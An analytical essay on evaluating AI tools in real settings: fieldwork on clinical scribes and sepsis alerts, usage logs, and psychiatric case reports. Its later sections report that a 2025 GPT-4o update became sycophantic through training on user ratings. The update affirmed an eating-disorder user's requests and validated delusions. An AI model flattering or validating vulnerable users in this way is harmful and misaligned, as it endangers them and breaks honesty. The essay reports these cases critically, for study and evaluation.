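Duke could test the model on old records to measure how early it predicted sepsis, and it typically did so five hours before the patient showed clinical signs. No such test would have shown how much the results depended on the nurses, who got doctors to pay attention to the warnings. Another hospital that wanted the same results could therefore copy the software and leave out the nurses.

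Since the system's launch in November 2018, Duke has doubled its compliance with a national standard for treating sepsis within three hours, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed the system. This is encouraging, but the figure comes from the developer, compares results before and after the launch without a comparison group, and measures treatment, not survival. The abstract of *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a paper about a rival system, still describes the effect of such models as difficult to evaluate.

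Duke has since introduced Scout, a language model that searches and summarises patient records. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied its usage records, which cover 2,635 users and 80,465 tasks over 11 months, far more than an observer could watch. Of the care practitioners who completed the required course, 77.9% went on to use the system. But a count of completed tasks doesn't show whether a tired doctor opens the cited notes before trusting a summary, or whether someone else on the ward always does the checking.

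### Talking to the scribe

Much of the research on language models in hospitals relies on interviews. For *Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice* (2025), researchers interviewed 20 clinicians about using language models to write notes, ten of them both before and after a workshop where they tried two models. For *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, a team in California interviewed 25 physicians, including seven who had never used the tool. Doctors can say in an interview what they think of a tool, but they can't report habits they haven't noticed.

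*The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (Cresswell, 2026) examines a pilot in the English Midlands in 2025. An ambient scribe records a consultation and uses a language model to turn the conversation into notes. Cresswell's team interviewed 45 people, including managers and suppliers, and watched 29 consultations over 16 hours in two general practices and two hospital clinics.

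Many clinicians liked being able to look at the patient instead of the keyboard. But the scribe couldn't record what they saw or thought unless they said it aloud, so they began to announce their observations and reasoning. One general practitioner described speaking "as if there was a ghost in the room" and becoming "a bit more robotic". An observer in a hospital clinic independently noted that a clinician sounded mechanical at times. Some clinicians thought explaining themselves aloud was good practice, while others found it disruptive.

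This finding is the most useful one for benchmark designers. A test of a scribe normally scores the notes it produces from a fixed recording, but in these clinics the scribe was changing the conversation it recorded. The notes might score better because the doctor had learnt to speak as if dictating, and the score would not show what the patient thought of this.

Cresswell's team also found that editing took up much of the time the scribe was supposed to save. Clinicians and secretaries cut irrelevant detail and added missing doses. One general practitioner complained that reading about a previous consultation took five minutes, when their own brief notes would have taken 20 seconds. Others doubted that a generated letter would help them remember the patient as well as one they had written themselves. Cresswell cites an American trial in which time spent on notes fell from 10.3 to 8.2 minutes,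 so scribes may well save time elsewhere. The English pilot was also short, and staff spent some of it setting up templates they could have reused later.

Researchers could have found the missing details without visiting a clinic. Medical Economics (2026) reports an evaluation in which physicians reviewed 356 scribe notes and found omissions in 18% and invented material in 11.5%, although 94.7% of the notes had no significant error. Learning whether doctors stop checking after dozens of good notes would take much longer fieldwork. So would detecting the loss of skill that a British review warns of, according to SelectScience's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences, study finds* (2026).

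Time-and-motion studies, in which observers time activities under fixed headings, are more structured than ethnography and can help answer questions about time. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* describes a five-month study of this kind at Singapore General Hospital. Such studies give better figures than an ethnographer's impressions, but observers would not record a doctor's robotic speech unless someone had thought to include a heading for it.

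### Nepali in the wrong alphabet

Some problems are obvious as soon as the right person tries the tool. An emergency call centre in Ohio announced that people could text it in 55 languages, with software translating the messages for its staff. Lara Downing, a social worker whose team helps immigrants and refugees, wanted to know what to tell her clients. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes what happened when her team visited.

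Downing brought two colleagues to test the system in their own languages. The software could read Nepali only in Devanagari, the script of printed Nepali. Most Nepali speakers in the area come from a community that fled Bhutan, and they text almost entirely in the Latin alphabet. Downing's Nepali-speaking colleague wasn't sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard. The Arabic speaker also had trouble because the system handled only Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use for texting.

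The centre's staff didn't know how well the software worked because the supplier had given them no evaluation data. A person texting for help wouldn't know that a machine was translating, so they would have no reason to avoid slang or suspect a misunderstanding.

A benchmark that included messages in Latin script could easily have caught the Nepali problem, but its designers would first have needed to know how people in this community write text messages. The software could have scored very well on a standard test set of Nepali sentences in Devanagari and still been useless to Downing's clients.

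Court and colleagues call their work a case study, and it doesn't amount to an ethnography. The visitors sent test messages and didn't watch a real emergency. They can't say how many people the software has failed, or whether anyone has come to harm.

### More work at a technology company

Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, studied an American technology company with 200 employees. Ye visited regularly for eight months, sitting in on meetings and watching people work, and the researchers held more than 40 interviews. In an interview for Berkeley's business school, Ye said they had started without a hypothesis about whether AI would reduce work or increase it.

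They concluded that AI was making work more intense. Employees took on tasks that would previously have gone to someone else, or that nobody would have attempted. They sent the AI requests at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so natural breaks disappeared. They also kept several tasks going at once, and some ran more than one AI agent while doing something else.

Employees described using the AI as exciting, but when they talked about their work as a whole, some said they felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off. A survey asking people to rate the tool after each use would have recorded the excitement and probably missed the strain. A coding benchmark cannot measure either. Trials that time one task at a time would count each faster task as time saved and also miss the extra tasks.

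The evidence that AI caused the strain is weaker. The company may have been growing or facing a deadline, and Ye and Ranganathan did not compare it with a similar company that wasn't using AI. Employees may also have misjudged how their workload had changed, as the programmers in METR's trial misjudged their own speed. The researchers say the study is in progress, and its account of how AI spreads work through the day is worth testing in other workplaces.

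### What builders do before there is a score

Besides studying how people use a tool after release, researchers can study how it is built, which can show how its test scores were produced. Zając (2024), in *It Takes a Village to Raise Clinical AI*, observed and interviewed medical staff and AI engineers in Denmark and Kenya during a project to develop software for reading chest X-rays. Zając found that regulations, commercial pressure and differences in how people understood the task all affected the choice of labels for the X-rays. These labels then serve as the right answers when the model is tested, so missing a finding that matters in a Kenyan clinic but has no label can't lower the model's score.

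Szymanski and colleagues observed a team developing a teaching chatbot. The team wanted examples of good advice from real consultations with university instructors. They decided against recording any, because recording might have changed the conversations and damaged the trust between instructors and consultants. They staged a few consultations instead, but had only four participants and disliked the hesitations and short replies in the transcripts.

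Next the developers built a program that played an instructor with a problem, and 18 teaching experts typed advice to it in more than 130 conversations. A language model rated the simulated instructor's questions from good to excellent, using criteria that a developer had written. The developers needed more material to train the chatbot, so they generated 1,000 artificial conversations in the same style, which they had no time to evaluate directly.

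Experts helped write the criteria for judging the finished chatbot. But they couldn't see how a change in wording would affect the automated judge's scores, so they made only small edits. When the developers asked them to rate whole conversations, the experts found the work tedious, and the developers took over much of the rating.

Each decision was a sensible response to a real obstacle. Together they meant a chatbot for advising instructors was trained mostly on invented conversations, and people who weren't teaching experts did much of the judging. The final score wouldn't show this, and a developer writing up the project afterwards might leave out the abandoned plans. Szymanski and colleagues watched only one small team, so they can't say how common such compromises are.

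Other builders have plenty of test results but don't know how to act on them. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who develop products based on language models, in fields including healthcare, law and education. Suppose a company's chatbot gives an employee the wrong answer about parental leave. The instructions to the model may be bad, the search software may have fetched an old policy, or the model may have misread the right one. The developers can't tell which of these to fix from a test that only marks the answer wrong.

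Many of these teams used "vibe checks", in which they tried the product and judged informally whether its answers seemed right. Van der Maden and colleagues defend the practice as a necessary adaptation to unpredictable models and want researchers to help teams make it more systematic. Their evidence comes from 45- to 60-minute video interviews, so it covers what developers say they do. Someone who observed a team for a month might find that the checks are more careful than they sound, or that one confident person makes all the decisions.

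### What a small sample can detect

Fieldworkers can visit only a few places, and some of the best-known studies involve surprisingly little observation.

| Study | Subjects | Observation | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beede and colleagues | Users | Regular visits to 11 clinics over 8 months | Clinic nurses |
| Elish | Builders and future users | About 15 hours | About 20 hours |
| Cresswell | Users | 16 hours | 45 people |
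| Court and colleagues | Users | Short visits to one centre | None reported |
| Ye and Ranganathan | Users | Regular visits to one company over 8 months | More than 40 |
| Szymanski and colleagues | Builders | 70.8 hours over 12 weeks | Developers and experts |
| van der Maden and colleagues | Builders | None | 19 people |

The formula for rare drug reactions, $1-(1-p)^n$, applies here too, with $p$ as the share of cases that have a problem and $n$ as the number of independent cases an observer watches. For a 95% chance of being present for at least one problem, the observer needs

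$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

An observer would need to watch 59 consultations to have a 95% chance of being present for a problem that occurs in 5% of them. For a problem that occurs in 0.1%, the number rises to 2,995, far more than one person could watch in a normal study. Even if the scribe had been running in all 29 consultations that Cresswell's team watched, they would have had a 77% chance of being present for a problem that occurs in 5% of consultations, and a 25% chance for one that occurs in 1%.

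Observers can also miss problems that occur in front of them. If they recognise only a third, the number of cases they need to watch to find a problem that occurs in 5% of cases rises from 59 to 179. This matters for AI scribes, because an observer without medical training can hear a doctor speak oddly but may not know that a dose is missing from the notes.

Repeated observations of the same doctor are not independent. Suppose one doctor in 20 signs every generated note unread. An observer who watches 59 consultations with a single doctor has only a 5% chance of finding this habit, because that doctor either has it or doesn't. Watching 59 doctors once each raises the chance to 95%. For habits that belong to a person or a ward, another month in the same place adds little, and the observer would do better to visit somewhere else.

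Some researchers, including Cresswell's team, stop collecting data when new interviews no longer produce new themes, a point they call saturation. This rule is practical, but it can miss rare problems. If only one person in 50 would mention a particular problem, there is a 40% chance that none of 45 interviewees will mention it.

Ethnographers reply that they don't choose cases at random, so these figures can underestimate what they find. The Ohio emergency centre used interpreters for about 4,000 of its 670,000 calls in 2024. Someone listening to random calls would need to hear about 500 to have a 95% chance of hearing one with an interpreter, in any language. Downing instead brought a Nepali speaker. Her choice depended on knowing the community, the kind of practitioner knowledge that people praise.

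They also point out that fieldwork isn't meant to estimate frequency. One failed message in Latin script was enough to show that "supports Nepali" was misleading. This is a good reply as long as ethnographers avoid making claims about frequency themselves. When they write that clinicians "often" did something, based on four sites, readers are likely to take it as an estimate for clinicians in general, which the study can't support.

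A few dozen well-chosen cases can be enough to reveal frequent problems that nobody expected. Fieldwork is very unlikely to catch rare but disastrous errors, such as an AI scribe recording the wrong drug once in 10,000 notes. Hospitals need error reports or automated checks on very large numbers of notes to find those.

### When people know someone is watching

People may behave differently, perhaps better, when observed. Cresswell's observers watched clinicians who had agreed to take part and who described themselves as confident with technology. A doctor who disliked computers might have quickly given up on the scribe.

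These biases don't always undermine a finding. If enthusiastic volunteers complain that editing takes too long, reluctant users probably won't be happier. If a nurse signs a draft unread with a researcher beside her, she presumably does so at least as often alone. Good behaviour is much harder to interpret, since it may last only as long as the visit. In Cresswell's study, clinicians also described the stiff speech in interviews and blamed the scribe, which makes nervousness about the observer a less likely explanation.

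Observers usually guard against this by staying longer. People get used to a visitor, and it's difficult to perform for eight months while doing one's job. In the Thai clinics, nurses with a crowded waiting room had little time to perform. Sixteen hours spread over four sites gives less protection, so Cresswell and colleagues were right to combine observation with interviews.

When workers fear that their employer disapproves of AI, concealed use is a bigger problem for observers than workers performing for them. Participants in *Configuration Work* (2025) described a climate of self-censorship, in which workers under-reported their use of AI and kept quiet about the practices most likely to cause trouble. An observer in the office might see no AI use, because the worker would wait and use a chatbot at home.

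The researchers therefore set up a studio away from the workplace. Over six to eight months, participants redo parts of their work there, alternate between working alone and talking as a group, and can admit to things they would hide from a manager. This should bring out more secrets, but the researchers lose the main advantage of fieldwork, which is seeing work where it normally happens, and depend on what participants choose to recreate.

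### Who decides what it means

Two observers can watch the same office and write different accounts. Ye and Ranganathan saw people sending requests to an AI over lunch and called it intensification, but an enthusiastic manager might have called it engagement. Observers may also have loyalties. Beede worked for Google, which had made the eye-screening system, and Elish was collaborating with the team behind Sepsis Watch. In Szymanski's study, the observer belonged to the development team, although she avoided leading its work or steering its final decisions.

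Researchers try to limit this in several ways. Four members of Cresswell's team coded the interviews and notes, and the wider group met to discuss what didn't fit their framework. In van der Maden's study, two researchers coded three interviews separately and then compared the results. Szymanski and colleagues relied on memos and discussions among themselves, and didn't measure agreement between coders.

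Agreement between colleagues is fairly weak evidence that an interpretation is right, because people with the same training can make the same mistake. Evidence of another kind would be a better check. If AI pushes work into lunch and the evening, the times on employees' messages and code changes should shift toward those hours after a company introduces it, and shift less at similar companies that don't. The Thai study has had a roughly similar check. Its observers said that poor photographs were a serious obstacle, and Brant and colleagues later counted many ungradable photographs in India.

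Some ethnographers would object that counting can't verify meaning, and they have a point about whether a doctor experiences a scribe as a helper or a ghost. But if a hospital buys or rejects software because of an ethnographer's account, it's reasonable to ask what evidence would have changed the ethnographer's conclusion.

### Models that change before the study ends

Fieldwork is slow compared with the pace of change in AI. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026) studied small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria between July and October 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release, but was published three years later. Van der Maden's interviews were about a year old at publication. Neither study is a good source for whether the models current in December 2026 make a particular mistake.

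Cresswell and colleagues respond to this objection by arguing that rapid change is also a problem for randomised trials, which normally need the treatment to stay the same, and that hospitals therefore need quicker studies carried out while staff are learning to use a tool. An observer can at least notice an update and ask what it changed. This is a fair argument for doing fieldwork alongside trials, but not instead of them.

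Findings about an AI tool's errors can go out of date sooner than findings about the people who use it and the conditions they work in. Complaints that a scribe leaves out doses may be obsolete after the next release. A new translation model may read Nepali in Latin letters well, but the people in Ohio will still be texting that way, and anyone testing the new model needs to know that. The problem with poor photographs seen in the Thai fieldwork turned up in India years later. Doctors were reluctant to take warnings from nurses long before Sepsis Watch, and a better algorithm won't necessarily change that.

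Researchers could keep up with changing software better by making short return visits than by publishing one long study after it has changed. Cresswell's observers returned to three of their four sites about a month after the scribe was introduced. They didn't return to the fourth because staff there weren't using the scribe regularly.

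## Case reports and testers' impressions of AI models

Fieldwork takes months, but professional testers of AI models, and clinicians whose patients use the models, can notice a problem within days. Their judgement is the closest equivalent in AI to a doctor's bedside experience, and it can be wrong in many of the same ways.

### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, and it supplied them.

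OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, software scores the model's responses using several reward signals, and the model becomes more likely to write responses that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made changes to memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

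Before the release, the company's own benchmarks generally looked good, and so did the ratings and habits of the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, in the kind of "vibe check" that van der Maden and colleagues found among other developers. Some of these staff said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. Managers therefore had to weigh good results against a few people's unease, and they released the update because trial users had liked it. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

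Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. A New York Times investigation, reprinted in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the testers had identified the fault quite precisely.

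OpenAI then promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model early and comment on it. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's explanation to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a system fails.

This is probably the best example in AI of experienced people noticing what the tests had missed. The trial users were also reporting their experience, but their impressions were misleading because people enjoy flattering answers, and a thumbs-up records only that enjoyment. The testers had the advantage of knowing earlier versions well and having a written description of how the model was supposed to behave.

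The testers' unease is also famous because it turned out to be justified. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and hasn't published how often testers felt uneasy about a harmless one. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. Then only

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.3} \approx 23\%$$

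of their warnings would point to a serious fault. That would still justify delaying a launch for a few days to look for one, but not cancelling every update that somebody dislikes.

Testers may also notice sudden changes more easily than gradual ones. The Decoder reports that the March version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. That same month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders received many puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025).

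### What doctors reported

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. Users and their relatives then wrote to him about such cases. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* describes his plan to study the problem, which begins with doctors publishing case reports.

An early case report, *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025), describes bromide poisoning in a 60-year-old man who came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. Bromide can cause paranoia and hallucinations, and his blood contained more than 200 times the normal upper limit. He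 recovered over three weeks in hospital.

The doctors had good evidence that bromide caused the man's illness, but much weaker evidence that ChatGPT had led him to take it. They never saw the conversation and didn't know which version he had used. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning. The man recalled reading that bromide and chloride were interchangeable, which the doctors thought probably referred to uses such as cleaning.

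*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports a case of delusions for which the chat log was available. The patient was a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis. After 36 hours without proper sleep, she began asking GPT-4o whether her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. It told her a full download of his consciousness wasn't possible, but it became more encouraging as she pressed on through another sleepless night. It wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing she could communicate with her brother.

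She recovered within a week on antipsychotic medication. The delusion came back three months later, after she had stopped the medication, resumed taking a prescription stimulant and lost sleep while travelling. By then ChatGPT was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and it had done little to encourage the delusion. Pierre and colleagues think the chatbot clearly helped the first delusion to form, but acknowledge that the second episode makes coincidence more plausible. Sleep loss and the stimulant were present both times, so their effects can't be separated from the chatbot's in her case.

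Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, also obtained a transcript. A man in his 30s had taken a large amount of psilocybin, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and then slept about five hours in total over six nights. GPT-4o repeatedly affirmed that he was having a spiritual awakening, even after he reached hospital and asked what mania was. But it also advised him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of his illness. The chatbot's influence on his treatment is easier to trace, because he cited its advice when he refused an antipsychotic. He stopped taking the same medicine during a later admission, though, so he may have had other reasons too.

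Two more reports are similarly ambiguous. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of messages in which a chatbot had suggested she had supernatural powers. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who was responding poorly to treatment for psychosis while spending most evenings alone with a chatbot.

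| Report | Conversation record | What else could explain the illness |
|---|---|---|
| Eichenberger and colleagues | None | Little, once doctors had measured the bromide |
| Pierre and colleagues | Chat log | Sleep loss, a stimulant, an existing mood disorder |
| Shah and Morrin | Transcript | Several drugs, sleep loss, stress |
| Aquilina | Thousands of messages | A physical illness with fever and confusion, sleep loss |

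Vandenbroucke's explanation of how doctors noticed thalidomide's harm also applies here. Bromide poisoning became rare after American regulators removed bromide from medicines, so even one case stands out. Psychosis is much more common, and patients had delusions about new technology long before chatbots existed. A psychiatrist who meets a deluded patient with a long chat log can't tell from that case alone whether the chatbot caused the delusion, made it worse or only gave it a subject.

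Doctors are also more likely to write up a dramatic case than an uneventful one. Nobody is likely to publish a report about a frightened person who followed his chatbot's advice to see a doctor. Shah and Morrin's patient recalled giving the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor or other healthcare professional.

The published evidence is also thinner than some summaries imply. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a "case-based synthesis", counts an expert commentary and a literature review among its cases. *The Parallel Consultation*, another review, concludes that such evidence can suggest how chatbots might reinforce delusions but can't establish that they do.

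### Looking for a denominator

Case reports don't show how common a problem is, so Østergaard's team searched the hospital notes of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients (Fortune, 2026) for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". They found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed their mental health (Aarhus University, *New research*). The most common problems involved delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders.

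Østergaard told PsyPost that these patients were only "the tip of the iceberg", since doctors didn't routinely ask about chatbots. He is probably right that the search missed many cases. But the 38 might also include some people who would have become just as ill without a chatbot.

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee noticed more patients arriving with delusions related to AI and then checked the records, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) report that 28 (0.013%) of the 215,712 people who had received mental health care since December 2022 had psychosis that had apparently worsened with chatbot use. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these cases and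 to have set off new symptoms in previously healthy people in only three.

For 17 of the 28, this was their first psychotic episode. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. Another possible explanation is that doctors ask more about recent habits when they first meet a patient.

OpenAI, which could count conversations directly, estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap somewhat. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the Australian Psychological Society puts the first group at about 560,000 people and the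 second at 1.2 million.

These estimates are very sensitive to mistakes by the software that flags conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose 0.05% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the software catches 80% of them but wrongly flags three in every 10,000 other users. It would flag 0.07% of all users, and about 43% of those flags would be wrong.

Even a perfect count wouldn't show how many people ChatGPT had harmed, because some of its users would have psychosis or mania anyway. Bergson and colleagues say that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's figures, which include an estimate that 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania. The resemblance means very little, because Bergson's team counted patients over more than three years, while OpenAI counted users in a week and individual messages.

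### Turning the reports into tests

OpenAI now includes emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide in its standard safety tests for new models. It developed its approach using real conversations, user research and the help of more than 170 clinicians, who wrote ideal answers, rated responses or gave advice. OpenAI doesn't say whether published case reports played any part.

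One of the new tests has more than 1,000 conversations related to mental health. An automated marker judged that an October 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 92% of them, compared with 27% for the previous version. Failures on the test therefore fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%. OpenAI estimated that failures in real conversations fell by 65%. The two figures needn't match, because the test cases are deliberately hard, but someone who saw only the test result would probably overestimate the improvement in real conversations.

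Clinicians also compared answers from the new GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o. In the conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, they found 39% fewer undesirable answers from GPT-5. They agreed with one another on whether an answer was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, and two people guessing would agree at least half the time. Their judgments are therefore a useful but not very precise standard for the tests.

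The case reports help test designers most by showing how these conversations develop. GPT-4o's first answer to the woman looking for her brother was fairly sensible, and a test that scored only that reply might have passed it. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that risk builds up over days or weeks, so safety tests should follow whole conversations over time. OpenAI has added a set of long conversations to its tests. Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations, while the newer GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge a delusion.

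### A standard form for a misbehaving model

Jihoon Jeong, a physician who works in an engineering department, has adapted doctors' checklist for writing case reports to AI models. *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) proposes a report with 13 sections. The writer first records the model's version and instructions and what prompted the concern, then sets out the findings, a diagnosis, other possible explanations and a plan for follow-up. One section is for the model's own account of its behaviour. The writer also grades the evidence, from Level 1 for anecdotes and self-reports to Level 4 for an experiment that another research group has repeated.

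Case reports on AI models would be more useful if they recorded the model version. The doctors who treated a man with bromide poisoning couldn't say whether he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, so nobody can check whether later versions fixed the fault. A section on other possible explanations would also discourage people from blaming the model too quickly.

Jeong's 20 example cases give the format much weaker support. Eight are field observations, all self-reports by one AI agent, Hazel_OC, on the social platform Moltbook. In one, the agent reported that 76 of the 312 instructions it received in a month were ambiguous and that it had never asked for clarification. Jeong calls this "Clarification Aversion Syndrome". Many models may really have this habit, but a language model can produce precise figures without having measured anything. Jeong grades all eight cases as Level 1 and concedes that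 four of the conditions he named from this agent's reports may be parts of a single pattern.

The case on the GPT-4o update relies on OpenAI's public statements, so it adds a diagnosis but no new evidence. Only one of the 20 cases reaches Level 3, and none reaches Level 4. In the Level 3 case, Jeong had two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 play a game in which each could cooperate or betray the other. Without special instructions, they cooperated in about 95% of rounds, but they mostly betrayed each other when Jeong told one to be aggressive and the other never to lose.

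This is a clear result from 20 matches, but it comes from a controlled experiment and doesn't show that case reports work. Jeong's attempt to extend it to other games is less convincing. Instructions changed the chosen measure of behaviour by 22 percentage points in the word game Codenames and 24 in chess, yet after rescaling he gives Codenames a score of 0.35 and chess 0.10. Their ranking therefore depends on the rescaling.

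A better test of the format would give several people the same incident and check whether they reach the same diagnosis. M-CARE is a reasonable template for recording incidents, but until someone runs that test, its list of disorders is mostly speculation.

### Where a field observer might have helped

No trained field observer helped discover these problems. OpenAI's testers were employees doing their usual work, and the psychiatrists met their patients after the problems had begun. Their reports are good evidence that companies should listen to people with long experience of models or of the patients who use them, which companies can do without hiring an ethnographer.

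Sending observers into people's homes would have been a poor way to find the cases of psychosis. If OpenAI's figure of 0.07% is roughly right, an observer who followed 60 randomly chosen users for a week would have about a 4% chance of including at least one person with possible signs of psychosis or mania. For a 95% chance, the observer would have to follow nearly 4,300 users. Few people would want an observer present while they asked a chatbot about a dead brother at three in the morning, and those who agreed might behave quite differently.

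An ethnographer inside OpenAI in April 2025 could have observed the testing and the launch meetings, and noted whether testers warned managers about sycophancy and whether the managers understood what they meant. Without such notes, outsiders have to choose between the company's account and what employees told a newspaper months later.

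## What conversation logs and mass interviews show

Østergaard's team had to search hospital notes for mentions of chatbots, but OpenAI could look for signs of psychosis in the conversations themselves. AI companies hold conversation logs for hundreds of millions of people, so anyone who wants to send observers into hospitals and offices has to explain what the observers would learn that the companies can't already find in those logs.

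### The case for reading the logs

Google sampled 14,653,926 interactions with its Gemini models over two weeks in April 2026. In *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) sorted them into more than 800 occupations, 4,000 work tasks and 300 household activities. A kind of request that made up one in 100,000 interactions would appear about 147 times in a sample that size, but an observer would have little chance of seeing it even once.

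Large samples also reveal patterns that nobody at a single site could notice. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, found that conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, tens of thousands of Americans shared a year of their ChatGPT conversations. Health questions peaked around 5 and 6 in the morning, when they made up about one conversation in eight. In Google's data, car mechanics and industrial mechanics used AI to interpret test results and trace electrical faults, and sent images and video unusually often.

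Users also have less reason to perform for a log than for an observer, although some presumably hold back because they suspect the company is reading. And companies can repeat the analysis quickly. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in late October, covers messages up to September, whereas a field study can take years to appear.

All this is evidence about ordinary use, which benchmarks are supposed to lack. In August 2024, CDT (2024), an American technology policy advocacy group, could still complain that AI companies gave outsiders no information about how people ultimately used their products, but that complaint is now much weaker.

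### How the companies count conversations

Anthropic's tool Clio, described in 2024, uses Claude to group similar conversations so that researchers can study the groups without reading individual chats. One analysis in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) applied Clio to about 2.8 million conversations from three weeks in late 2024 and matched the groups to O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. Anthropic reported in its September 2025 *Economic Index* that the share of conversations in which users handed over a complete task had risen from 27% to 39%.

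In *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI and outside economists estimated that about 10% of the world's adults were using ChatGPT by July 2025. They had language models label a sample of about 1.1 million conversations, and no researcher saw what users had written, according to the HBS AI Institute. According to Harvard's *The fear*, the team compared the labels with human judgements and tested the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users had agreed to share. Users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages, asked ChatGPT to do something in 40%, and expressed themselves in the remaining 11% (UNU, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*).

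In Google's study, Iscenko and colleagues found some AI use in occupations that employ about 88% of American workers. But in the median occupation with any use, people used AI for only 21% of the tasks. The second figure is a helpful correction to headlines about adoption, and no observer could have produced it.

The study is much weaker on benefits. Iscenko and colleagues calculate that AI's help at home could be worth about $100 billion a year in the United States, assuming it saves people an average of 30 minutes a week. They acknowledge that a completed conversation doesn't show that the user saved time or achieved anything.

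### What the companies leave out

Eileen Guo reports in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, an article for MIT Technology Review, that researchers complain AI companies publish only the data they want people to see. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," said Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford.

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that recent company reports don't mention erotic or pornographic conversations, and *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these reports don't estimate how much people talk about politics. In Rutgers University's count, 7.8% of conversations were about politics, government or law, and 53% of those concerned the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation.

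Companies also draw conclusions that suit them. Iscenko and colleagues report finding no evidence that AI is about to cause massive automation and displacement of white-collar work. But their detailed analysis leaves out Google's tools for automated coding and paid use of the Gemini API, which businesses use to build the model into their own software. Those are among the first places to look for automation. The paper lists these omissions, so a careful reader can allow for them, but only Google can run the missing analysis.

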